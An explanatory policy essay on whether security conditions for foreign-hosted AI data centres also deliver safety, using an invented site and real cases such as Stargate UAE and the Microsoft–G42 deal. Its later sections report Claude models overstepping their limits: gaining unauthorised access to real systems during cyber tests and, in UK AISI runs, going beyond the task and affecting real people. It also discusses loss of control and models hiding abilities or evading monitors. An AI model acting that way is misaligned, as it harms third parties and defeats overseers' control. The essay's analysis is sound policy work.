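# Where security and safety conditions on hosted AI compute coincide, and where they part

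## What hosting foreign AI compute involves, and what security and safety mean

Hosted AI compute is computing power located in one country that does artificial-intelligence work for companies from another. It comes from specialised chips, often many thousands in one data centre, which AI companies use mainly for training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer its users. Training produces a set of learned numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the permission of the company that made it.

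Countries including the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) host such sites or want to. Governments attach security conditions to them, such as protecting the model weights, vetting staff, checking customers and reporting breaches. Some people also want safety conditions, to guard against a model that does serious harm through its users or through its own behaviour. The two kinds of condition often look alike on paper, so a government might hope that meeting the security conditions would also meet the safety conditions without extra work. People disagree about how far it would.

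### An invented site

Arden is an imaginary data centre in a middle power, meaning a country with some influence that is neither the United States nor China. A US cloud company owns the chips and runs the building, which makes it the compute provider. Its main tenant is a US frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models. The developer trains its next model at Arden and serves its current one from there to users in the region. The middle power is the host state, and the United States is the exporting state because its export law governs the chips.

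The developer owns the weights, but they are stored on the cloud company's machines. In an ordinary set-up the chips process the weights unencrypted, so an engineer with deep enough access could copy them, whatever the ownership terms in the contract. Such an engineer would work for the cloud company, which hires most of its Arden staff locally. A local contractor supplies the guards and electricians. The developer has almost nobody on site, and its researchers log in from California.

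The cloud company can see the names, bills, hours of use and network traffic volume of its customers, which are the developer and a few smaller firms that rent the leftover chips. Only the developer can see the people who type requests into the model. The host government can see information about either group only if a law or an agreement entitles it to. Its law still applies to the building, everyone who works there and the data on the machines. US law also applies to both companies, because they are American, and to the chips in any country.

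The nearest real counterpart is Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, though its ownership is more complicated. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated in November 2026, lists the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. G42 pays for the buildings, and the US firms OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The UAE's national-security adviser controls G42. OpenAI's weights would therefore be stored on hardware that probably belongs to a firm very close to the host government, a complication that the Arden example omits.

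Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts in December 2026, with the computing power of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a full gigawatt around January 2028. These dates are uncertain because the group's latest satellite image is from November 2025.

### Four places to write a condition

A condition on Arden has to be written down somewhere, and the choice of document settles who can enforce it.

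The exporting state can put a condition in the export licence, which is the permission to ship the chips. The penalty for a breach is a fine or a halt to further chip exports. The host state does not write the licence, but it may negotiate the terms at a higher level. For example, the campus that includes Stargate UAE is based on a government-to-government framework, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

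A host state that screens foreign investment can also make its approval depend on written undertakings. It could ask the cloud company for almost anything at that point, because construction has not begun. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the American screening body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign investment in US data-centre businesses. The committee is therefore a model for the host state's agreement at Arden, not a party to it.

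The contract between the cloud company and the developer can also set conditions. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises data-centre companies to write export-control duties into their commercial agreements and to monitor customers' activity over time. A contract can be far more detailed than a licence, and the parties can change it quickly. But the government is usually not a party to it, and if both companies profit from a breach, they have little reason to object.

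The last of the four, host-state law, binds every company in the country, including those that have not agreed to any conditions, and courts and inspectors enforce it. But it is slow to write and hard to tailor to a single site.

### Security and safety

Specialists disagree about where to draw the line between safety and security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates them by what needs protecting. Safety work tries to prevent harm that a system might do to the world, and security work protects the system from hostile outsiders. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line. It defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and a secure system as one that withstands technical interference,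 such as a cyberattack or a leak of its source code.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead propose dividing the two by intent, so that accidents belong to safety and attacks to security. They compare this to sending a message over a noisy line. A checksum catches random errors, but a forger can recompute it, so catching forgery requires a cryptographic code. The distinction has a precedent in nuclear diplomacy, where negotiators, as Qi and colleagues point out, have long treated preventing accidents and preventing malicious acts as separate subjects, with separate treaties.

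For a site like Arden, though, the rule is awkward because it classes much deliberate misuse as a security matter. Lin and colleagues' leading example is an attacker who tricks a language model past its filters to get malicious code. Suppose instead that one of the developer's customers pays his bills, passes every check and uses the model to plan a poisoning. Nobody has attacked the data centre, and the guards, vetting and encryption all work as designed, but they don't prevent the harm. If this counts as a security matter, security conditions seem to cover it by definition, and a government could believe it had dealt with misuse when none of its conditions address it.

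It is more useful to sort conditions by the harm they are meant to prevent. A security condition is a requirement meant to stop hostile people or states from stealing, sabotaging or gaining access to chips, models or data. A safety condition is a requirement meant to stop a model, whoever runs it, from causing serious harm through misuse or its own behaviour. Four threats can then be classified as follows.

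| Threat | An example at Arden | Aim that covers it | Stake of the other aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A technician copies the weights for a foreign intelligence service | Security | The thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards |
| Sabotage | An intruder wrecks the cooling, or hides code in a model during training | Security | An altered model may go on to harm people |
| Misuse | An approved customer uses the model to write malware | Safety | Some customers are hostile parties whom a check should have kept out |
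| Loss of control | The model acts in ways that nobody authorised and nobody can stop | Safety | The model may break through the same defences as a human intruder |

The last row refers to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen without a hostile human, so a list of conditions written with spies in mind can miss it.

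The argument that security and safety overlap rests mainly on the right-hand column. A break-in can be the first step towards a harm that safety is meant to prevent, and Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition of safety. That is surely right, but security alone does not make a system safe. Lin and colleagues mention a medical AI system that is well protected against data breaches but still unsafe because of the biases built into it.

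### The siting question and the strikes of March 2026

The clearest recent statement of the security side is *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, a scoping paper dated 3 August 2026 from Brookings, a Washington think tank. It opens a nine-month research project, with funding from Google.org. Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions, rather than whether the most advanced AI infrastructure should ever be located abroad.

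The workload matters because training and inference have different location requirements. Users notice delay, so inference benefits from being near them. Training has no users waiting and can go wherever power and permits are available. Arden does both, so its conditions have to cover a finished model and one still in training.

Brookings groups the risks of foreign siting under four heads:

- Compromise: theft of weights or other intellectual property, sabotage, or covert access that lets an outsider spy on AI systems or manipulate them.
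- Jurisdiction: a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and even a close ally's interests can differ from Washington's.
- Dependency: once enough American computing stands abroad, host states gain leverage in a quarrel, and moving out is expensive.
- Physical vulnerability: the buildings may stand within range of somebody's weapons.

This list is written from the exporting state's perspective. The host would see the second and third items differently, because legal powers and leverage would let it enforce its own conditions, including those on safety. Neither misuse by a paying customer nor loss of control is among the four items. Leaving them out is reasonable in a paper about national security, but it shows that a security analysis can look complete while omitting half of the threats in the table.

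Data centres had already proved vulnerable to physical attack five months earlier. On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two in the UAE were hit directly, and a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions.

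Cloud companies plan for failures. AWS divides each region into at least three physically separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that other data centres can take over when one goes down. This works well when a single building is lost, but much less well when an enemy targets several. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

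Protecting a data centre from missiles and drones is a security need with hardly any safety counterpart, because wrecking the data centre stops a model without making it more dangerous to anyone. The usual physical protections were of little use since, as Chan noted, guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Brookings adds that reinforced buildings and air defences are costly and may fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones, and that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

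The UAE is revising its 5-gigawatt AI project after Iranian attacks, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). A dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). That makes sense against drones, but it probably makes other threats harder to manage, because there would be more places where somebody has to guard weights, vet staff and monitor what the models do.

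### Requirements that both aims share

Most conditions are less one-sided than air defence. The same requirement can serve both security and safety, but difficulties arise when someone has to decide how strict to make it, whom to monitor under it and when it has been met.

If a model begins to do something alarming during training, safety depends on a quick and certain way to halt the run. But security, in the definition Lin and colleagues use, includes keeping a system available under attack, and an emergency stop gives an intruder another way to shut the system down. Safety and security engineers would both accept a well-guarded switch, but they would disagree about how many people should have access to it. Inspection raises a similar difficulty, because the openness that helps outsiders judge whether a model is safe may also help attackers find its weaknesses.

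The two fields also measure success differently. Accidents follow patterns, so with enough data an engineer can estimate how often they will happen. Attackers look for the weakest point and adapt. A failure that chance would produce once in a million uses, Qi and colleagues observe, may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. Security reviewers therefore tend to plan for the worst case, and safety reviewers have more use for frequencies. A log that is good enough to reconstruct one break-in may be no help in counting a model's small, routine failures. (The contrast weakens with a model that works against its overseers, because that model is itself something like an adversary.)

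Five requirements appear on both lists:

- Weight protection obliges the companies to keep anyone from carrying off the model, which denies it to rival states and also keeps it behind the developer's safeguards.
- Insider controls limit what any one employee can see or do alone, whether that employee is a spy or merely reckless.
- Customer checks establish who is renting the chips, who owns that firm and, in stricter forms, what it will use them for; security leans on the first two answers and safety on the third.
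- Misuse monitoring means that someone watches how customers use the chips or the model, looking for an intruder on a hijacked account or for a legitimate user with a harmful project.
- Incident reporting obliges companies to tell a government what went wrong, which for security means a breach and for safety also means a model that failed, or that someone misused, with no breach at all.

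## The case that security conditions already bring most of the safety benefit

A separate list of safety conditions may add very little once a host government has settled the guards, vetting, encryption and customer checks for a site like Arden. A thief who steals a model can run it without its developer's safeguards, so other safety measures achieve little until the weights are secure. Security conditions also have legal force, inspectors and political support, which safety conditions mostly lack. On this view, a host that wants safer AI gains most by tightening the security conditions it already has.

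Parts of this case come from sources with different interests, and the full case goes further than any of them does alone. Microsoft presents its security agreement with the Emirati company G42 as covering responsible AI too. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that conditions on chip exports could secure responsible AI development as well as better cybersecurity. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that supplying computing power abroad, with safeguards, would help the United States shape the rules for AI.

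### What a thief gets

The point about theft is the strongest part of the case. The developer at Arden can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for abuse, ban customers and withdraw a faulty model. These measures depend on systems the developer controls, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, which the developer also can't patch or recall. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing.

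Even after a model's weights are stolen, some other safety measures still matter, such as the filters on the developer's own service, for everyone who uses it. Securing the weights keeps a dangerous ability scarce only for a time. Egan notes that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. Through distillation, a rival can also train a comparable model on an existing model's answers without access to its weights.

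The bigger gap in the reasoning is that protecting the weights doesn't create any safeguards. If Arden's tenant has poor filters, perfect security stops outsiders from exploiting them, but the tenant's own customers still can.

### What governments use their leverage for

The UAE offers good evidence that security conditions change what companies do. Microsoft and G42 needed US licences to bring advanced chips into the country, and the US government was worried about G42's Chinese connections. G42 removed Chinese equipment that one of its representatives valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had seen workers remove and discard Huawei hardware. A voluntary code of conduct would probably not have led G42 to give up that much equipment.

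However, G42's holdings in Chinese companies reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, which the same national-security adviser oversees. To CSIS, this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment. Washington also used its leverage to get G42 to distance itself from China. An export licence could also require tests for dangerous abilities, but only if the exporting state wanted them. Egan describes chip controls as a bipartisan priority in the United States, but that support is for keeping chips from rivals, and a host can't assume that it extends to safety.

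A host has room to tighten its existing security controls, but doing so alone may push some customers to a laxer site, where their models are less secure than before. The controls that CSIS saw matched ordinary American commercial practice, and CSIS doubted that such controls would stop a hostile state. But a G42 executive told CSIS that compliance already cost too much and that the company was losing customers to competitors with looser controls. The executive wanted Washington to apply one standard worldwide.

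### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

Supporters can most easily point to the package from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In *Microsoft and G42 partner to accelerate AI innovation in UAE and beyond* (2024), Microsoft announced that an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement would govern the partnership's work on security, trade law and responsible AI. An assurance agreement is a binding contract in which companies promise governments to meet listed security and conduct standards. Despite its name, this one is between the two companies, which developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says in *Microsoft’s $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE* (2025) that the companies also consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress and adapted the text to their suggestions.

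Both companies commit to meeting or exceeding US standards in the areas below. Most of the information about the measures listed comes from G42 or press reports, as relayed by CSIS. It is often unclear whether the agreement requires a measure or G42 adopted it for some other reason.

| Area | Publicly known measures |
|---|---|
| Cyber and physical security | G42 adopted more than 100 controls from SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security and privacy measures. The data centres reportedly use military-grade encryption. |
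| Export controls and technology transfer | G42 reportedly needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. |
| Data protection | By G42's account, its encryption would let a foreign government obtain customers' data but not read it. |
| Responsible AI | G42 reportedly may not use Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance. The two companies and an Abu Dhabi university set up a foundation to promote standards. |
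| Know-your-customer (KYC) checks | G42 documents describe stricter checks, with particular attention to customers who train frontier models. |

Less is public about auditing. Microsoft mentions a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards, but doesn't name an auditor or give any results. Press reports that CSIS cites describe audits by US Defense Department contractors, who look for weaknesses that China could exploit. That is genuine outside scrutiny, but it wouldn't show whether G42 keeps its promises on responsible AI. The CSIS authors toured a 21-megawatt site in late 2024. They found G42's claims plausible and could not fully verify them. (The UAE government paid for some of the delegation's travel, though not for the research.)

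Microsoft has announced the headings, but neither company appears to have published the clauses. Outsiders can't tell what counts as a breach, what the penalty is or whether either government can impose it. The secrecy matters most for responsible AI, because the term has no settled meaning comparable to that of a numbered control in SP 800-53, which anyone can look up. Without the wording, outsiders have almost nothing to check.

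The reported surveillance ban is the best evidence in the package that security brings safety. It limits what an approved, paying partner may do with the technology. But somebody negotiated it as a separate promise. This suggests that a security deal is a good occasion to obtain safety conditions, though it doesn't show that the security conditions would have delivered the same benefit without the ban.

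### The UAE chip licences

The security conditions have so far been tried on a fairly small amount of compute. Microsoft says that licences from the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, using a mix of A100s and newer H100s and H200s. It says the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025, this time using the more advanced GB300s. An H100 has roughly three times the computing power of an A100, so the two batches together come to about a tenth of what Epoch AI expects from the first phase of Stargate UAE.

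Neither administration's conditions are public in full. Microsoft describes the 2025 conditions only as "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Axios' *Scoop* (2024), citing unnamed sources, gives more detail on a licence for a Microsoft-operated facility, which one source said the US government approved in September 2024. Under these terms, Microsoft must deny access to anyone from a country under a US arms embargo, anyone on the Commerce Department's list of restricted parties and anyone under Treasury sanctions. It must also deny access to people physically in China and to staff of the Chinese government or of any organisation headquartered there. The licence also forbids using the site to train models for people from embargoed countries.

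That last term depends on who the customer is, not on what the model can do, though it looks the most like a safety condition because it concerns what happens on the chips. Under the reported terms, a Chinese firm could not train a harmless translation model at the site, but an American or Emirati firm could train a model with dangerous biological knowledge there. A government worried about the second case would need a different clause.

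The compliance arrangements around the licence are more promising. According to CSIS's summary, G42's documents list inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and a duty to notify the US authorities of non-compliance. A government that wanted safety conditions could add safety questions to those inspections, which would surely be easier than creating a new inspectorate. This is a better argument for starting with security than the claim that security conditions already bring most of the safety benefit.

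### The validated data-centre programme and the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to offer foreign data centres advance approval as "validated end users". The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that an operator would meet strict security requirements once, and exporters could then ship chips to it under a general authorisation instead of applying for many separate licences.

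CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation, gives the programme's guidelines as they stood in August 2026. They called for a credible plan for, or a track record of, meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, complying with US export law, and respecting human rights. The human rights condition is closer to a safety condition because an operator could fail it without any hostile outsider being involved.

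The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, expanded this programme worldwide. Egan describes its three tiers. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, and adversaries such as China and Russia had none. Companies in the large middle group of countries could buy limited quantities without a licence, and more if they met security standards and gave up Chinese technology. American companies could build abroad if they met security standards and kept most of their AI computing power in the United States.

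The rule also split validated operators into two kinds. Universal operators, from the United States and certain allies, could build in most of the world under a single authorisation, while national operators had to build in specified locations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Their baseline security duties would have started on 15 January 2026, a year after the rule appeared, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

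For the view that security delivers safety, the rule's most important new provision was a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. An adjustable threshold of computing power determined which models the control covered, according to AGORA's database entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Egan calls the control the first attempt to regulate the flow of frontier AI software. Unless an exception applied, Arden's developer would have needed a licence to send its finished model there from California, and the rule attached security requirements to such transfers. The argument from theft calls for a legal duty to protect the weights at a foreign site, and these requirements came close to that.

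The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Its stated reasons were commercial and diplomatic. The Bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and a threat to American innovation, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It also said the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to the research firm Kharon.

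According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule nevertheless stayed on the books, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that nobody had ever enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the repeal covers the control on weights.

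The fate of the validated data-centre programme is less clear. The programme predates the Diffusion Rule, so a repeal could either end it or restore its October 2024 form. The Bureau's summary of the new rule does not mention the programme, although the rule amends Part 748, which contained its guidelines. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports two different outcomes, saying in one place that the Bureau removed the programme's whole framework and in another that it erased the system of caps. Until the Bureau clarifies this, a host cannot count on advance approval.

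### What the repeal means for the argument

Officials dropped the control on model weights for reasons unrelated to safety, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on security rules for safety. They had wanted the control to protect an American lead. When they came to see the wider rule as bad for business and diplomacy, they could drop it without showing that stolen models had become less dangerous. Meanwhile, the same document strengthened the part of the policy that had firm support, keeping computing power from Chinese companies, by restricting their remote use of chips in other countries.

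Defenders of the view can fairly reply that governments repeal safety rules too, that losing an unenforced rule removed no working protection, and that developers still have commercial reasons to guard their weights. A host could also write the requirement into its own law. It would be wise to state there that the purpose includes safety, so that a later government would at least have to address that purpose before dropping the requirement.

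The repeal also ended the worldwide licence requirement, so American licences reach host states unevenly. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters still need licences for advanced chips going to three groups of countries, and now for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as well. The UAE is in one of the three groups. The UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada are not, so an ordinary chip shipment to an Arden in one of them generally needs no licence to which conditions could be attached. In the five newly listed countries, American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, so an Arden in Brazil would probably be exempt too. The legal force the argument relies on is therefore strongest where Washington trusts the host least. Elsewhere the host has to supply most of it, through its own law, investment approvals or contracts.

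### The CNAS case for promoting compute abroad

Egan urged the Trump administration in July 2025 to set clear security standards in whatever replaced the Diffusion Rule. None of the four measures in the Bureau's summary of the new rule is a security standard for data centres. Her main worry in the report, though, was that the United States was restricting too much and offering too little.

Egan had plenty of evidence of resentment. Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's exclusion from the top tier "incomprehensible", and the European Commission insisted that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. Israel and India also objected. Egan also points to China's programme of building digital infrastructure abroad, which shows that countries will accept inferior technology when better technology is too expensive or too complicated to obtain. This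 limits how strict the conditions can be, because a host that finds them too onerous may buy Chinese equipment and avoid them all.

She proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying other partners with less than frontier-level computing power. Australia and the UK would become trusted partners at the frontier. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would get secure data centres, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. She also wants tougher enforcement against smuggling, and work with standards bodies on data-centre security and risk management.

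Egan argues that when allies adopt American models and safety practices, those practices become the de facto standard. This is plausible for a country that mostly uses American models, but less so for one that uses American chips to build its own. An Emirati official quoted by CSIS was open about wanting platforms "that we control, we own", and an American developer's safety practices do not come with the chips. The safeguards Egan proposes for the Gulf, at least as her summary describes them, are also measured against America's lead, which reveals little about whether a model is safe.

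Egan takes accidents seriously. She compares unsafe AI development abroad to poor biosafety in foreign laboratories, which she thinks may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Whatever the pandemic's origin, the comparison does not help the case for relying on security, because a laboratory can vet its staff and lock its freezers and still release a pathogen through careless procedure. Preventing that takes rules about how people do the work, and a training run at Arden would need such rules too.

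## The case that security conditions leave gaps or work against safety

Security conditions tend to leave out rules about how people carry out a training run, and critics disagree about how much this matters. The milder critics think security conditions are useful but incomplete, and would add safety terms to the same licences, contracts and laws. The harsher ones think security and safety conflict, so that some security conditions make a site less safe. A host that agrees with the harsher critics may have to loosen some of its security or take some decisions away from its security officials.

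### Four jobs for the cloud company

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version of the milder view. Egan, one of its eight authors, later argued for promoting American compute abroad, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help enforce money-laundering rules. A regulator could then deal with a handful of cloud companies, and would need to consider only the few customers large enough to train or run a frontier model. The providers would have four roles. Heim and colleagues don't sort these by aim, but their examples make it fairly easy to do so.

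| Role | What the cloud company would do at Arden | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect the building, hardware and network, and so the weights and training data | Security directly, and safety through the prevention of theft |
| Record-keeping | Keep data on who used how much computing power, and when | Both: enforcing sanctions, and tracing a harmful model to its maker |
| Verifying | Check who customers are, and whether what they run matches what they declared | Mainly security for the identity check, mainly safety for the check on the work |
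| Enforcing | Slow, limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules | Whichever aim the broken rule serves |

Securing is the only one of the four roles that is much use by itself, because the others depend on a rule to check against. For instance, the cloud company could refuse to supply chips for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, but this works only where the government requires notice. Heim and colleagues built their American case study on Executive Order 14110, which required such notice, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If a host country adopted the four roles without any rules for developers, its cloud company would check names against sanctions lists and have little else to verify.

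Cloud companies also have limited information about what their customers do. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate how much computation each job used, mostly from data they already hold. But providers couldn't establish what data a customer had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. They could easily close an account but couldn't single out one dangerous model and block it. At Arden, the cloud company could tell a regulator that its tenant was running a very large training job, but not whether anyone had tested the model. Safety terms about testing therefore have to bind the developer directly.

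Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests what those terms could be. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Each duty would become stricter as models improved. Besides giving notice of a run, developers could later have to present a structured argument that it is acceptably safe, as nuclear power stations must, and eventually get approval for it. Regulators might also decide whether a developer could release a high-risk model.

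Security is only one of Belfield's four duties, but he would enforce them all by controlling access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for frontier training. Likewise, a country without a certified set of rules could not import the most advanced chips, so a host would need safety rules to have a site like Arden.

Belfield admits that his scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let companies manage without huge concentrations of chips. Egan describes a rapid fall in the computing power needed for a given ability, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move their work to laxer sites elsewhere. Belfield answers that frontier developers already assess risks when they plan an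 expensive run, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little burden. That is fair for notification and risk assessment, but less so for an approval that could delay a release.

The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggests that security can supply only part of a safety case. In August, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was unlikely. Several of its eight main claims were about the models themselves, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. An appendix lists weight protection as one of several ways to block harmful actions, alongside sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment). A security inspector at Arden could examine the locks and the sandbox, but would need different skills and access to judge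 whether a model was hiding what it could do.

### Who is acting and what the model does

The harsher critics start from the fact that security checks are mostly about who is acting, while safety checks are about what the model does. The licence terms reported for Microsoft's UAE site, for example, emphasise identity.

Suppose Arden's developer trains a model that will break into other people's computers to finish a task. The developer is a well-known American company with vetted staff, and it is not on any list of restricted parties. No intruder enters and no weights leave the building, so every security check correctly finds no violation, and the dangerous training run continues.

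So far this is only a gap, which the milder critics could fill with another condition. It becomes a conflict if a good security record earns a company less scrutiny. Advance approval for foreign data centres followed a similar logic, sparing trusted operators repeated licensing. A company trusted for its ownership and security may well deserve quicker deliveries, but it would be a mistake to extend that trust to whatever the company trains.

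Something close to the imagined case happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner company had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's actions affected real people and organisations.

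The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards in all these cases, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way. But they do show that harm can occur when everyone involved is trustworthy. A customer check would rightly have passed Anthropic, its partner and the British government.

Defenders of security conditions can reply that security can cover more than identity. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre calls an AI system that secretly works against its user or developer a new kind of insider threat, one that requires new ways of testing and monitoring. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) treats loss of control as a matter for national-security officials. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, lead the evaluation of advanced models, and that officials plan for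 compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements are inadequate.

Anthropic's own explanation partly supports this reply. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security as well as two faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A properly isolated test would have kept the models in the four incidents off the internet. The British case is harder for the defenders, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice. It has since changed that practice, but some useful work will always require a model with internet access, and safety then depends on how the model uses it.

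The reply is therefore right about what security conditions could become. Conditions that only exclude hostile people would have to be rewritten to treat the model itself as a possible intruder and to require tests of its behaviour before it gets access to anything important.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Security works partly by limiting who knows what, but safety often depends on outsiders who can find a company's mistakes. Anthropic's search for incidents shows how outsiders can help even before they start work. The company first found three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts. It found a fourth in August, after assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks.

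METR's October 2026 review shows the drawbacks of secrecy more clearly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report to examine Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

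The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A host government that had read only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring and had no way to notice the error. It can now learn from the review which way to adjust its opinion, but it can't decide by how much because it still can't examine the examples.

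Deeper access does not necessarily produce more public evidence. METR saw extensive private data for a study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but it could also be a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous, and a security official worried about rival states would agree with it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more harmful because other experts might have read it differently.

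Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that a trusted reviewer's verdict is not enough. The study of loss of control has no settled methods yet, so reviewers must make difficult judgements, and Cotra wants outsiders to be able to check them. Published evidence lets developers copy each other's safety practices, which they can't easily discuss in private. It brings in scientists who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees. It also shows which reviewers are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, accepts that redactions and limited staff rule out complete openness. But an inspector at Arden who could report only a pass or a fail would provide almost none of these benefits.

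The best reply is that reviewers can see confidential material and still criticise a company in public. METR (2026) had private material from Anthropic when it reviewed an earlier risk report in May, and announced that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

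Safety researchers have little use for many of the secrets that matter most to security. A company can keep its encryption keys, guard rotas and network maps secret while publishing its test results and how often its monitoring misses something. But an exact account of how a model evaded its monitors would be useful both to researchers and to anyone who wanted to evade them again.

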